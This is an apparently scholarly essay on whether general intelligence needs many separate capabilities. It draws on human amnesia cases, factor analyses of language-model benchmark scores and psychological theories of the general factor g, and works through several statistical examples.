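AI developers compensate for the gap in a model's memory in similar ways. They can let the model write notes to a file and read them later, or give it a retrieval system that searches stored text and adds relevant passages to its input. Hendrycks and colleagues regard both as workarounds.

Keeping memory outside the main mechanism is not a defect in itself. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a simple control unit and an unlimited tape for storage. It can compute anything that any other computer can, but only if the control unit writes the right things on the tape and finds them again.

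An assistant that uses a notes file or retrieval system can fail to recognise what will matter later, or fail to check for it when it does. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant in March that her son is allergic to nuts, and in June asks it for a birthday cake recipe. A search of its notes for "cake" won't find the allergy. The notes serve as memory if the assistant recognised in March that the allergy would matter and checks for such things before it suggests food, without relying on the mother to remind it.

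A substitute can also hide a missing capability without replacing it. Jon regularly visits a laboratory in London and usually takes a lift from the underground station to the street. One day the lift was out of order, so he climbed 171 steps. He told the researchers he had taken the lift as normal, and when they asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" On most days he would have been right, and nobody would have noticed that he was inferring rather than remembering. Elward and Vargha-Khadem write that people with developmental amnesia often answer questions about events this way, and can seem to have no memory problem.

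A language model with no record of an earlier conversation can likewise give a plausible account of it from general knowledge. To find out whether a tool has replaced memory, testers should ask about something like the day the lift was broken, where a sensible guess would be wrong.

Notes can replace some kinds of memory better than others. H.M. got better at mirror drawing with practice but didn't remember practising. An AI model with a notes file and frozen connections is nearly the opposite, since it can keep a record of its practice but the practice doesn't change the network. It can write advice to itself, which may be enough when a skill is easy to put into words. Notes are a much poorer replacement for skills that are hard to describe, such as recognising a face or judging how hard to grip an egg.

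### How long should the list of requirements be?

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) proposes 23 requirements, including causal reasoning, having a body, taking part in institutions, and symbol grounding (a connection between a system's symbols and what they stand for). Bakshi argues that none of the 23 reduces to any other, so progress on one need not bring progress on the rest. Bakshi examines only six in detail and calls the other 17 candidates.

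Even if Bakshi is right that the requirements are distinct, they may not all be necessary. Sight doesn't reduce to touch, but blind people have general intelligence without it. Bakshi separately counts a property as necessary if a system without it would fall short of general intelligence in "some non-trivial class of domains". Sight and memory for events would both pass this test. A blind person, for example, can't drive an ordinary car or match paint colours. The test identifies properties whose absence makes a mind narrower. Every such gap would be disqualifying only if a general intelligence had to be able to master every domain, which would exclude humans.

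Bakshi's conclusions about individual requirements are more cautious than the list. Bakshi says the evidence doesn't establish that general intelligence requires a body, and calls a body "neither sufficient nor necessary" for symbol grounding, because other physical sensors might provide it. Grounding could therefore be achieved in more than one way, as in the revised list above. Bakshi doesn't think retrieval is one of those ways, since it gives a model more text but no contact with what the text describes.

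In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of a single line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They see general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and they hold that this ability varies by degree along many dimensions. They consider a scoring formula that penalises serious incompetence in important tasks, as Fourati's does. They argue that any such formula is arbitrary because another formula that is about as plausible would give a very different result.

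Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a bizarre mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. This is convincing for isolated errors, but the loss of a whole capability is different. H.M.'s amnesia affected almost every task that lasted longer than he could stay focused on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can describe this as a failure across many goals and environments, but their account gives no fixed point at which a range becomes too narrow to count as general, and they would say that no such point exists.

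Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that human intelligence is general. They point out that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this kind of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

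If they are right, the human cases can't show that a general mind can lack a capability, because no human has a general mind. But their own proposal brings back something like a conjunction. Superhuman adaptable intelligence is intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. A system must therefore meet the standard for every important task, although the standard applies to what it can learn rather than what it can already do. H.M. would do very badly by this standard because he lost most of his ability to learn, even though he kept his IQ. Whether long-term memory is necessary therefore depends heavily on whether intelligence means having abilities or being able to acquire them.

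### A core with replaceable parts

The human cases are consistent with two claims about what general intelligence requires. It may require a small core of capabilities, while others are replaceable. It may also require a minimum level of each important capability, but no more than that. Both claims can be true, and A.Z.'s limited but sufficient memory fits the second. The human cases contradict the stronger claim that every capability on a long list is necessary.

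It is harder to say what belongs in the core. The people with amnesia could all reason and hold information in mind for a short time, and all had learned a great deal at some point in their lives, so these are reasonable candidates. However, researchers chose many of them because their reasoning was intact, and IQ tests include reasoning and short-term memory but not memory of last week. A person who lost reasoning or short-term memory would therefore score lower almost by definition. The cases are much better evidence that some capabilities don't belong in the core than that the remaining ones do.

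A shorter list of requirements also weakens the argument that few designs can qualify. If a system must meet three requirements and there are three ways to meet each, there are 27 possible combinations, even if each system uses only one way per requirement. Some combinations may be impractical, and developers may all prefer the same one, but the requirements alone would not force separate projects towards a single design.

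## Do capabilities rise and fall together across AI models?

Of the 1,000 imaginary designs described earlier, about one met all ten requirements if the requirements were independent, and 500 did if every design that met one requirement also met the rest. Real AI models fall somewhere between these extremes. Researchers have tried to find out where by giving many models the same tests and checking whether the models that do well on one also do well on the others.

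Researchers use correlations to measure whether capabilities rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that models' scores on them rise and fall in perfect step, 0 means that there is no such tendency, and −1 means that one score falls as the other rises. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts that Charles Spearman observed one in people in 1904 and proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, explained it.

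### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose five models take three tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Facts | Maths | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 65 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 15 |
| D | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 20 |

We can calculate the correlation between facts and maths from each score's distance from the test's average. The scores are evenly spaced, so we can count this distance in steps of 5 points for facts and 10 for maths. Models A to E are then −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on facts, and −1, −2, 0, 1 and 2 on maths. Multiplying each model's two numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9. The largest possible total for these numbers is 10, so the correlation is 0.9. The same method gives 0.9 for facts and images, and 0.8 for maths and images.

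Principal component analysis summarises such a set of correlations. It first rescales the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components, until there are as many components as tests.

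Here the first component gives facts a weight of 0.59 and the other two tests 0.57 each, so it is close to a plain average of the three. It accounts for 2.73 of the tests' total variance of 3, or 91%. The second component, which contrasts maths with images, accounts for 7%. Researchers call the first component a general factor when it is this dominant and all its weights have the same sign.

If all the weights are about equal, the first component's share of the variance depends almost entirely on the number of tests, n, and their average correlation, r:

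share ≈ (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With three tests and an average correlation of 0.87, the formula again gives 91%. A share means little without the number of tests, because even four completely unrelated tests would give each component 25%.

Many researchers use factor analysis, which is closely related to this method. It assumes that some of the variation on each test is specific to that test, for example because of odd wording, and is used to find common factors only in the rest. Its percentages therefore tend to be lower.

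### Four studies of language models

The earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), analysed 29 language models released between June 2021 and January 2023. It found three factors, which it named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so models that were strong in comprehension tended to be strong in the other two as well. With so few models, the statistical fit was well below the usual standard. Kearns (2025) describes the study in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

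*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample from a public leaderboard. It narrowed 3,862 models, many of them near copies of one another, to 591 distinct ones. All 66 correlations among the 12 tests were positive, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

The researchers had expected a general factor with four group factors under it, corresponding to the human abilities of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, but that model gave impossible results. A model with a single factor fitted poorly. Their final model has a general factor, a smaller factor for reading and knowledge, and some adjustments made after seeing the data. It is therefore better evidence for a strong general factor than for any particular set of abilities beneath it.

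Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at 0.76 or more.

Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of short reasoning puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. The largest factor in his initial analysis accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared.

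| Sample | Tests | Average correlation | Share of largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 models | 34 language tasks | 0.56 | 33% of common variance |
| 591 models | 12 tests | 0.73 | 66% of all variance |
| 4,395 models | 19 kinds of puzzle | 0.64 | 72% of common variance |
| 156 models | 10 benchmarks | Not reported | 75% of all variance |
| People, typically | Varied | 0.45–0.50 | 40–50% of all variance |

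The percentages in the last column aren't fully comparable because they come from different methods. Ilić and Gignac got 66% from factor analysis, but with 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, principal component analysis would have given at least 75%, by the formula above. The average correlations are easier to compare, and they are higher for language models than for people in every study that reports one.

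Part of this gap comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were unusually long, which reduces random error, and that none involved spatial ability. Their three specialist-knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were hardly separate tests. But even among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for purely verbal tests in people, so some of the gap seems to be real.

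A correlation of 0.73 is strong but still allows many exceptions. If scores follow a bell curve and two models are chosen at random, the one that does better on one test will also do better on another about 76% of the time. For people, the figure is about 66%.

Under the same assumption, roughly 90 of the 1,000 designs would score above the median on each of ten tests if the correlation between tests were 0.5, and roughly 190 would if it were 0.73. Each test added as a requirement still removes some designs, but far fewer than if the tests were independent.

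This estimate applies only to designs that resemble the models in these studies, which are not a random sample of possible designs. As Kearns notes, companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Most of the models also share an architecture. A very different kind of system might have a mix of strengths and weaknesses that none of these models has.

The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that researchers can't discover the structure of abilities unless their tests cover most of the relevant ones, which took psychologists decades to achieve for people. It cites the conflict between Burnell's three factors and Ilić and Gignac's one as a sign that AI tests don't yet do so. The two results are closer than that, since Burnell's factors correlated with one another and Ilić and Gignac also kept a second factor. But Haznitrama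 and colleagues found a good example of incomplete coverage when they gave ten models an image version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test. Scores on it were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). Ten models are too few to put much weight on that number, but it suggests a broader set of tests could produce a weaker general factor.

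### How much of the correlation is model size?

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which would make scores correlate even if the tests had nothing else in common. Kearns tried to separate capability from size, which he measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in a network. For each kind of puzzle, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its size, then correlated the prediction errors between puzzles. A positive correlation means that models that score higher than their size predicts on one kind of puzzle tend to do so on another.

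The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for only part of the positive manifold. The remaining correlation is about as strong as the typical correlation in people. The curves were only moderately accurate, with size explaining 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the puzzle.

Kearns also makes the stronger claim that the general factor was an illusion created by size. He built what he calls a structured capabilities model, a factor analysis in which size directly influences the factors. Instead of one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance, this model produced two large ones with 41% and 36%, and a third with 14%.

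Kearns's own results indicate that transforming the scores, rather than including size, split the large factor. The structured model differs from the initial one in both respects. The transformation corrects for lucky guesses and stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale. For example, going from 95% to 98% correct removes more than half of a model's errors, but it looks tiny on the ordinary scale. Kearns also ran a version with transformed scores but without size, and its three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size to that version changed almost nothing.

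Two large factors can also coexist with a general one if they correlate with each other, as Burnell's did. Ilić and Gignac extracted two factors that correlated at 0.78, and they took this as a sign of a substantial general factor.

The first of Kearns's three main factors covers simple counting and parsing, the second covers tasks such as logical deduction and sarcasm, and the third covers puzzles that require keeping track of many steps. Each factor begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before. The factors may be different abilities, or they may mainly separate easy tasks from hard ones.

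### Has the general factor weakened?

The studies so far treat models from different years as one population. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, looked for changes over time. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, dating from February 2019 (GPT-2) to December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on new ones.

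Most of his results therefore concern five benchmarks:

- **MMLU** asks multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.
- **GSM8K** consists of grade-school maths problems in words.
- **MATH** consists of competition maths problems.
- **HumanEval** asks for short computer programs.
- **GPQA Diamond** asks very difficult science questions.

Only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks. Across these models, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance and weighted the benchmarks nearly equally.

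Some of that 90% reflects progress over time, since a model from 2025 will beat one from 2023 on almost any test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same warning about benchmarks that cover many years but few models. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell to 77%. That may still be a little high, because a straight line leaves some of the trend in place if progress was faster in some years than in others. Even so, models that scored above the line on one of these benchmarks usually did so on the rest.

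He then analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks (all but GPQA Diamond) or all five:

| Models included | Share on four benchmarks | Share on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| September 2024 onwards | 64% (4 models) | Too few models |
| All together | 93% (22 models) | 90% (19 models) |
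| All together, time trend removed | 81% (22 models) | 77% (19 models) |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% as a general factor breaking up. In 2023, laboratories were all training larger versions of much the same design, so their models improved at everything together. Later the laboratories began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before answering.

The 64% can't support this account, because it comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. For larger groups, he repeatedly shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation, and recalculated the components. With seven models and four benchmarks, 5% of the shuffled data sets had a first component of 64% or more. Chance would produce such a figure even more often with only four models.

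The fall from 92% to about 80% is only slightly better supported. Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain it, because models within one period came out close together. However, the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one only six, so progress over time contributed more to the earlier figure. Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when most models are near the top of a test, small accidental differences affect their order more. This would weaken the correlations even if no laboratory had specialised.

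He gives the most importance to another change, a rotation of the general factor. Adding one model, DeepSeek V3, to the analysis shifted the weights of the first component by 6.4 degrees. That is large compared with other steps, but the old and new weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 would mean no change. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set shifts the weights by almost as much, so the rotation may reflect that model more than a new era.

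### Looking for specialisation beneath the general factor

A strong general factor could hide specialisation. Two models may be equally good overall while one is better at science and the other at arithmetic. To look for this, Krakauer removed the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain one capability at the expense of another.

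But the method would have produced an average of about −0.25 whether or not there was any specialisation. Let e₁ to e₅ be what is left of one model's five standardised scores after the removal. These remainders contain nothing of the first component, so if each is multiplied by that component's weight for the benchmark, the results add up to zero. When the five weights are equal, the remainders themselves must add up to zero:

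e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅ = 0

This is true for every model, so the sum never varies and its variance is zero. The variance of a sum is the total of the separate variances plus the covariances between all pairs. If there are n benchmarks, each remainder has variance s², and the average correlation between them is r, then

n × s² + n × (n − 1) × r × s² = 0

and therefore

r = −1 ÷ (n − 1)

For five equally weighted benchmarks, arithmetic alone produces a correlation of −0.25 between the remainders. Krakauer's weights are nearly equal, ranging from 0.44 to 0.46 (exactly equal weights would be 0.447), so his correlation of −0.24 is about what the arithmetic predicts. With only two benchmarks, the correlation would always be −1, because one remainder can rise only if the other falls.

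The same constraint affects his analysis of four benchmarks, where the average correlation between pairs must be close to −0.33. Four of the six pairs kept the same sign from one period to the next, which he treats as evidence of a genuine trade-off. But all four were negative, and the constraint would make most pairs negative anyway.

Only the differences between pairs can be informative. These are three of the ten:

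| Pair | First component removed | Only the time trend removed |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | +0.59 | +0.86 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.53 | +0.90 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 | +0.47 |

The last column is a useful check because removing the time trend doesn't force the correlations to average any particular value. It shows no trade-off, since models ahead of their time at grade-school maths also tended to be ahead at difficult science. But the order of the pairs is similar in both columns. Grade-school maths is less closely correlated with difficult science than competition maths is, and less closely correlated with difficult science than with short programs.

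Krakauer calls these clusters reasoning and execution, but they could equally be hard and easy tests. Once good models all score close to 100% on grade-school problems, that test separates only the weaker models from the rest, while a very difficult science test separates only the stronger ones. Tests of similar difficulty would then correlate best, whatever skills they require, which would produce a pattern much like the one in Kearns's factors.

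Krakauer's data neither establish specialisation nor rule it out. His shuffling test found no second factor in any of the seven groups he tried, but in six of them it could not have found one. With all 19 models and five benchmarks, for example, a second component needed a variance of at least 1.48 to pass. The total variance is 5 and the first component accounts for 4.50, leaving 0.50 for the other four together.

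### One scale for every benchmark

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, goes further than describing a general factor and uses one to rank models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, and gives each model a single number for general capability. An S-shaped curve for each benchmark converts this number into an expected score:

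expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and a is the steepness of the curve. The difficulty is the capability at which a model is expected to get half marks. A single index can therefore compare models that took different benchmarks, even if they came out years apart.

The case for summarising a model's capabilities in one number is that almost any benchmark ranks models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small difference between these figures matters as much as their size. If maths benchmarks correlated much more strongly with each other than with other benchmarks, that would be good evidence of a separate mathematical ability. When the difference is small, we can learn little from the scores beyond how good a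 model is in general.

However, a single number does lose some information. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis and found one large component and a second on the edge of statistical significance. Models that scored high on the second were good at agentic tasks (carrying out a series of actions with software tools) but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. The title refers to Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

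The index works less well when people are placed on the same scale as AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single difficulty rating fits both. It therefore uses four dimensions of skill instead of one. So a general factor that ranks AI models well may be a poor way to compare them with people, and most definitions of AGI require that comparison.

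### Why uneven models can still rank alike

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. This seems to contradict the findings that scores on different tests correlate more strongly across models than across people.

In the invented table from earlier, facts and images correlate at 0.9, even though every model scores at least 50 points higher on facts than on images. The gap doesn't affect the correlation because the calculation subtracts each test's average first. Adding 50 points to every image score would leave all the correlations unchanged.

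Epoch's formula also allows one model to beat another on both easy and hard benchmarks while each model's scores remain extremely uneven. Take two benchmarks with difficulties of 130 and 180, both with a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 88% on the easier one and 5% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 155 should score about 92% and 8%.

Predictions about a model therefore depend on the comparison group. If a new model scores 75 on facts, the table suggests that it will score about 20 on images, because other models with similar fact scores did. Someone judging by human standards would expect a far higher image score. Mitchell's claim is right about predictions based on human standards, which are the kind most users make. They see a system solve advanced maths problems and assume that it can solve simple ones.

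Haznitrama and colleagues found real cases of this. One of their tasks was to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. People who could see a record of their earlier moves scored 0.98 out of 1. On a hard version that used only images, several models scored close to zero despite having the full record. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. Eight of the ten models did not do better in the conditions that people found easier, and some tended to do worse in them.

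Mitchell also describes a kind of unevenness that the correlation studies can't detect, because they use each model's average score over hundreds or thousands of questions. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark that some of the kiwis someone picked were small, and models did much worse. If the details lowered every model's score by a similar amount, the models would keep the same ranking, and the correlations would stay high without showing how easily the models were distracted.

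The method's most important limitation for the conjunctive view is that it cannot detect a gap that all models share. If every model in a sample scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the scores on that test would not vary. Their correlation with other scores would be undefined, so researchers would have to leave the test out. The general factor could then account for 90% of the variance in the remaining tests even though every model lacked the same essential capability.

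## Does a general factor show a single general ability?

A general factor summarises the correlations between test scores, in people and AI models alike. These correlations can arise without a single ability that a person or model uses on every test, so a general factor does not show that such an ability exists. If there were one, a general intelligence might need only that ability and not a long list of them.

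Finding a general factor adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves. Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that whenever the correlations among a set of tests are all positive, one can mathematically extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test.

The general factor also describes differences between people, and may not correspond to anything inside one person. If John has a better vocabulary than most people, the correlations suggest he is probably also better at rotating shapes in his mind, but they don't show that he uses the same ability for both. Kovacs and Conway imagine a meteor strike that leaves one survivor. That person would still have mental abilities, but there would be no general factor, because there would be no differences between people.

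### One cause or many overlapping processes

Spearman attributed the positive manifold to a single cause, which he described as mental energy. Later psychologists proposed mental speed or the efficiency of nerve signals. In each of these accounts, people with more of this one resource do better on every test.

Kovacs and Conway argue that the effects of brain damage are hard to reconcile with one ability behind all the tests, because damage can impair spatial skills and spare verbal ones, or the reverse. Test scores have also risen at different rates. Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic have risen by two or three points in half a century.

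A supporter of the common cause can reply that these changes affect narrower abilities below the general factor. The cause also need not be an ability. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of the general factor, denied that it was a mental process and suggested that it reflected the speed of all mental operations. This version of the common cause is harder to refute, but nobody has found a cause strong enough to account for the general factor. The condition of the brain's long-distance connections is a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variation in the general factor.

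Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor does not require a common cause. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. If two tests each add up the effects of ten equally important processes and share six of them, the tests will correlate at 0.6, even though the processes are unrelated and none of them affects every test in the full set.

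Thomson's theory has trouble explaining which tests correlate most. Repeating digits in order and repeating them backwards seem to share many processes, but they correlate only modestly. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Some very narrow tests are also closely related to the general factor, although they should draw on few processes. These objections apply to the assumption that tests sample processes at random, and a theory that specifies which processes overlap might avoid them.

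### Abilities that help one another grow

Correlations can also develop over a lifetime. A child with a better short-term memory can learn better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), call this mutualism and model it with equations that biologists use for species that benefit one another:

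growth of xᵢ = aᵢ · xᵢ · (1 − xᵢ ÷ Kᵢ) + aᵢ · xᵢ · (sum of Mᵢⱼ · xⱼ over the other abilities) ÷ Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i grow. Without this help, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off at its limit.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, under three sets of assumptions:

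| Limits on the abilities | Help between abilities | Typical correlation | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | About 0 | 0 |
| Correlated at 0.5 | None | About 0.5 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.05 for every pair | About 0.5 | 1 |

The second row shows a version of Spearman's account and the third shows mutualism. The two models produce almost the same results, and van der Maas and colleagues note that they are statistically equivalent in this case.

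We can see why by finding the point at which growth stops. Setting the equation to zero shows that each ability settles at its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the other 15 abilities. Solving for all 16 together gives

final level = (own limit + 0.2 × total of all 16 limits) ÷ 1.05

The abilities correlate because each includes the same total (the correlation is 0.51 if the limits are independent and vary equally). The total acts like a general factor, but it isn't a general ability. One person may have a high total because of an exceptional memory, and another because of a gift for language.

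The result doesn't require every ability to help every other, since the correlations stayed mostly positive when nearly a fifth of the links were harmful. Mutualism also fits the finding that test performance in the first three years of life barely predicts performance at 18, because the links need time to have an effect.

Kovacs and Conway doubt that learning in one domain helps distant domains as much as mutualism requires. They also argue that if mutualism were the whole explanation, very simple mental tasks should correlate in adults, and they cite reviews that found no such correlation. They think mutualism is more plausible within a domain, such as between vocabulary and reading.

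### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's own explanation, process overlap theory, is partly conjunctive. They propose that a typical test question requires both executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, and processes specific to its subject. Many kinds of question require the executive processes, so weakness in them lowers scores on many tests.

The theory gives the probability of answering a question correctly as a product with one term for each domain of processes involved:

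P(correct) = P(pass domain 1) × P(pass domain 2) × …

Within each domain, the model adds up how far a person is above or below the required level on each process. Suppose a puzzle needs two spatial processes as well as executive processes. If a person is 2 points above the required level on one spatial process and 1 point below it on the other, the sum is +1, which the model's S-shaped curve converts to a 73% chance of passing the spatial part. If the same person is 2 points below the required level on executive processes, the chance of passing that part is 12%. The chance of solving the puzzle is then 0.73 × 0.12, or about 9%, and perfect spatial skills would raise it only to 12%.

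This has the same form as the revised list of requirements that the human cases suggested. The theory doesn't require any one process for intelligence as a whole. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* restates the theory as saying that no single process is necessary for every question on every test.

Experiments on goal neglect, led by the psychologist John Duncan, provide some of the best evidence for a bottleneck. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits, read out the letters from one stream, and switched streams when a symbol told them to. Some never switched, though they could repeat the rule correctly before and after the task. Nearly everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test failed in this way, and very few people who scored above average did. When those who had failed were given feedback after each trial, they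 performed normally. They had the other skills the task required, but those skills didn't show when they failed to keep the rule active.

Kovacs and Conway also give an example that shows a limit of any correlation study. Some matrix puzzles require the solver to distinguish red, green and yellow. Among people with normal colour vision, differences in colour discrimination will have almost no effect on scores, so the ability won't show up in a factor analysis. But a completely colour-blind person who works out everything else has only a one in three chance of solving one such puzzle. An ability can therefore be necessary for a task and still explain none of the differences in performance when everyone tested has enough of it.

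### Why the correlation cannot reveal the rule

Two tests can correlate to almost the same degree whether the processes behind them multiply or add. Suppose that both tests use a shared process, a, and that each also uses a private process, b₁ or b₂. Each process is independently either weak (0.5) or strong (1), with equal chances. One test might then produce these scores:

| Shared process | Private process | Product | Average |
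|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the process values is the conjunctive rule, and averaging them is the compensatory rule. Each process has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.0625. If test scores are averages, the shared process accounts for half of the variance in each test, so the two tests correlate at 0.50.

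If they are products, the covariance between the tests is the variance of a times the square of the mean of b, or 0.0625 × 0.75² ≈ 0.035. The variance of each test is about 0.074, so the correlation is 0.035 / 0.074 ≈ 0.47. This difference is too small for any realistic study of AI models to identify the rule, especially since researchers wouldn't know the strength of the hidden processes.

A better test is to look for an interaction between the two processes. In the table, improving the private process under the product rule adds 0.5 to the score if the shared process is strong but only 0.25 if it is weak. Under the average rule, it adds 0.25 either way. However, the interaction depends on the scale, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, which removes the interaction. Researchers would need a scale that is meaningful in itself, such as the share of tasks completed.

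The experiments that replaced images of puzzles with written descriptions are a partial version of such a test. The descriptions should help good reasoners more than poor ones if vision and reasoning combine as a product, but help both about equally if they combine as an average.

Another approach is to plot performance against one component. If the component is necessary, the corner of the plot where the component is low and performance is high should be empty. Jan Dul, a management researcher, developed necessary condition analysis to test for this. The method draws a ceiling over the points and measures how much of the plot lies above it.

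In the example, a weak shared process limits the product to 0.5 and the average to 0.75, so both rules leave part of the corner empty. The clearest evidence of which rule applies comes from cases where the shared process is close to zero, because the product must then also be close to zero, while the average could still reach about 0.5.

An empty corner is also weaker evidence when abilities correlate strongly. Few AI models are very weak at one thing and excellent at everything else, so the corner might be empty because nobody has built one. Disabling one component of a strong model, such as its access to stored notes, would be more informative than waiting for such a model to appear.

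Comparing weak and strong groups gives another clue. Suppose that in a weaker group the shared process is either 0 or 0.5, and the private processes are the same as before:

| Group | Correlation if scores are products | Correlation if scores are averages |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (a is 0 or 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Stronger (a is 0.5 or 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The product rule predicts a stronger general factor in the weaker group, because failures of the shared process hide differences in everything else. Studies of people have often found this pattern, which Spearman called the law of diminishing returns. It also appears in comparisons between countries and between generations.

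This pattern gives some support to process overlap theory, but Kovacs and Conway designed the theory to explain it, and van der Maas and colleagues offer a mutualist explanation of it. Kovacs and Conway also predict that the same difference should appear between verbal and spatial tests of working memory, and be larger there than in tests of simple recall. This prediction provides a more independent test of the theory.

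The product rule would also predict the weaker general factor that Krakauer found in later, higher-scoring AI models, but that finding is too uncertain to test the rule.

The larger correlation studies of AI models don't settle the question either. Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of factors, so it assumes that strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. A strong general factor in such a study is therefore no evidence against a conjunctive rule, under which a high score requires strength in every factor.

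### Why AI models' scores might correlate

AI models' scores may have common causes that aren't abilities. One possible cause is the computing power that a laboratory uses for training. A model's number of parameters is a rough proxy for this computing power, which also depends on the amount of training text. Among 577 models, Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on the general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

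Release date is another partial explanation for the general factor, because newer models benefit from better methods, better hardware and more data at once. In Krakauer's sample, a straight-line trend over time explained 47% of the variation in scores on grade-school maths problems and 72% on very difficult science questions. But his results without the time trend showed that release date doesn't explain the whole factor.

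Krakauer also mentions overlapping training data and tuning models to known benchmarks, but doesn't measure either effect. If models learn different amounts from a similar mixture of text, those that learn more will tend to do better on every subject in it. Shared text couldn't explain why some models score higher than others, though, if every model learned equally well from exactly the same text.

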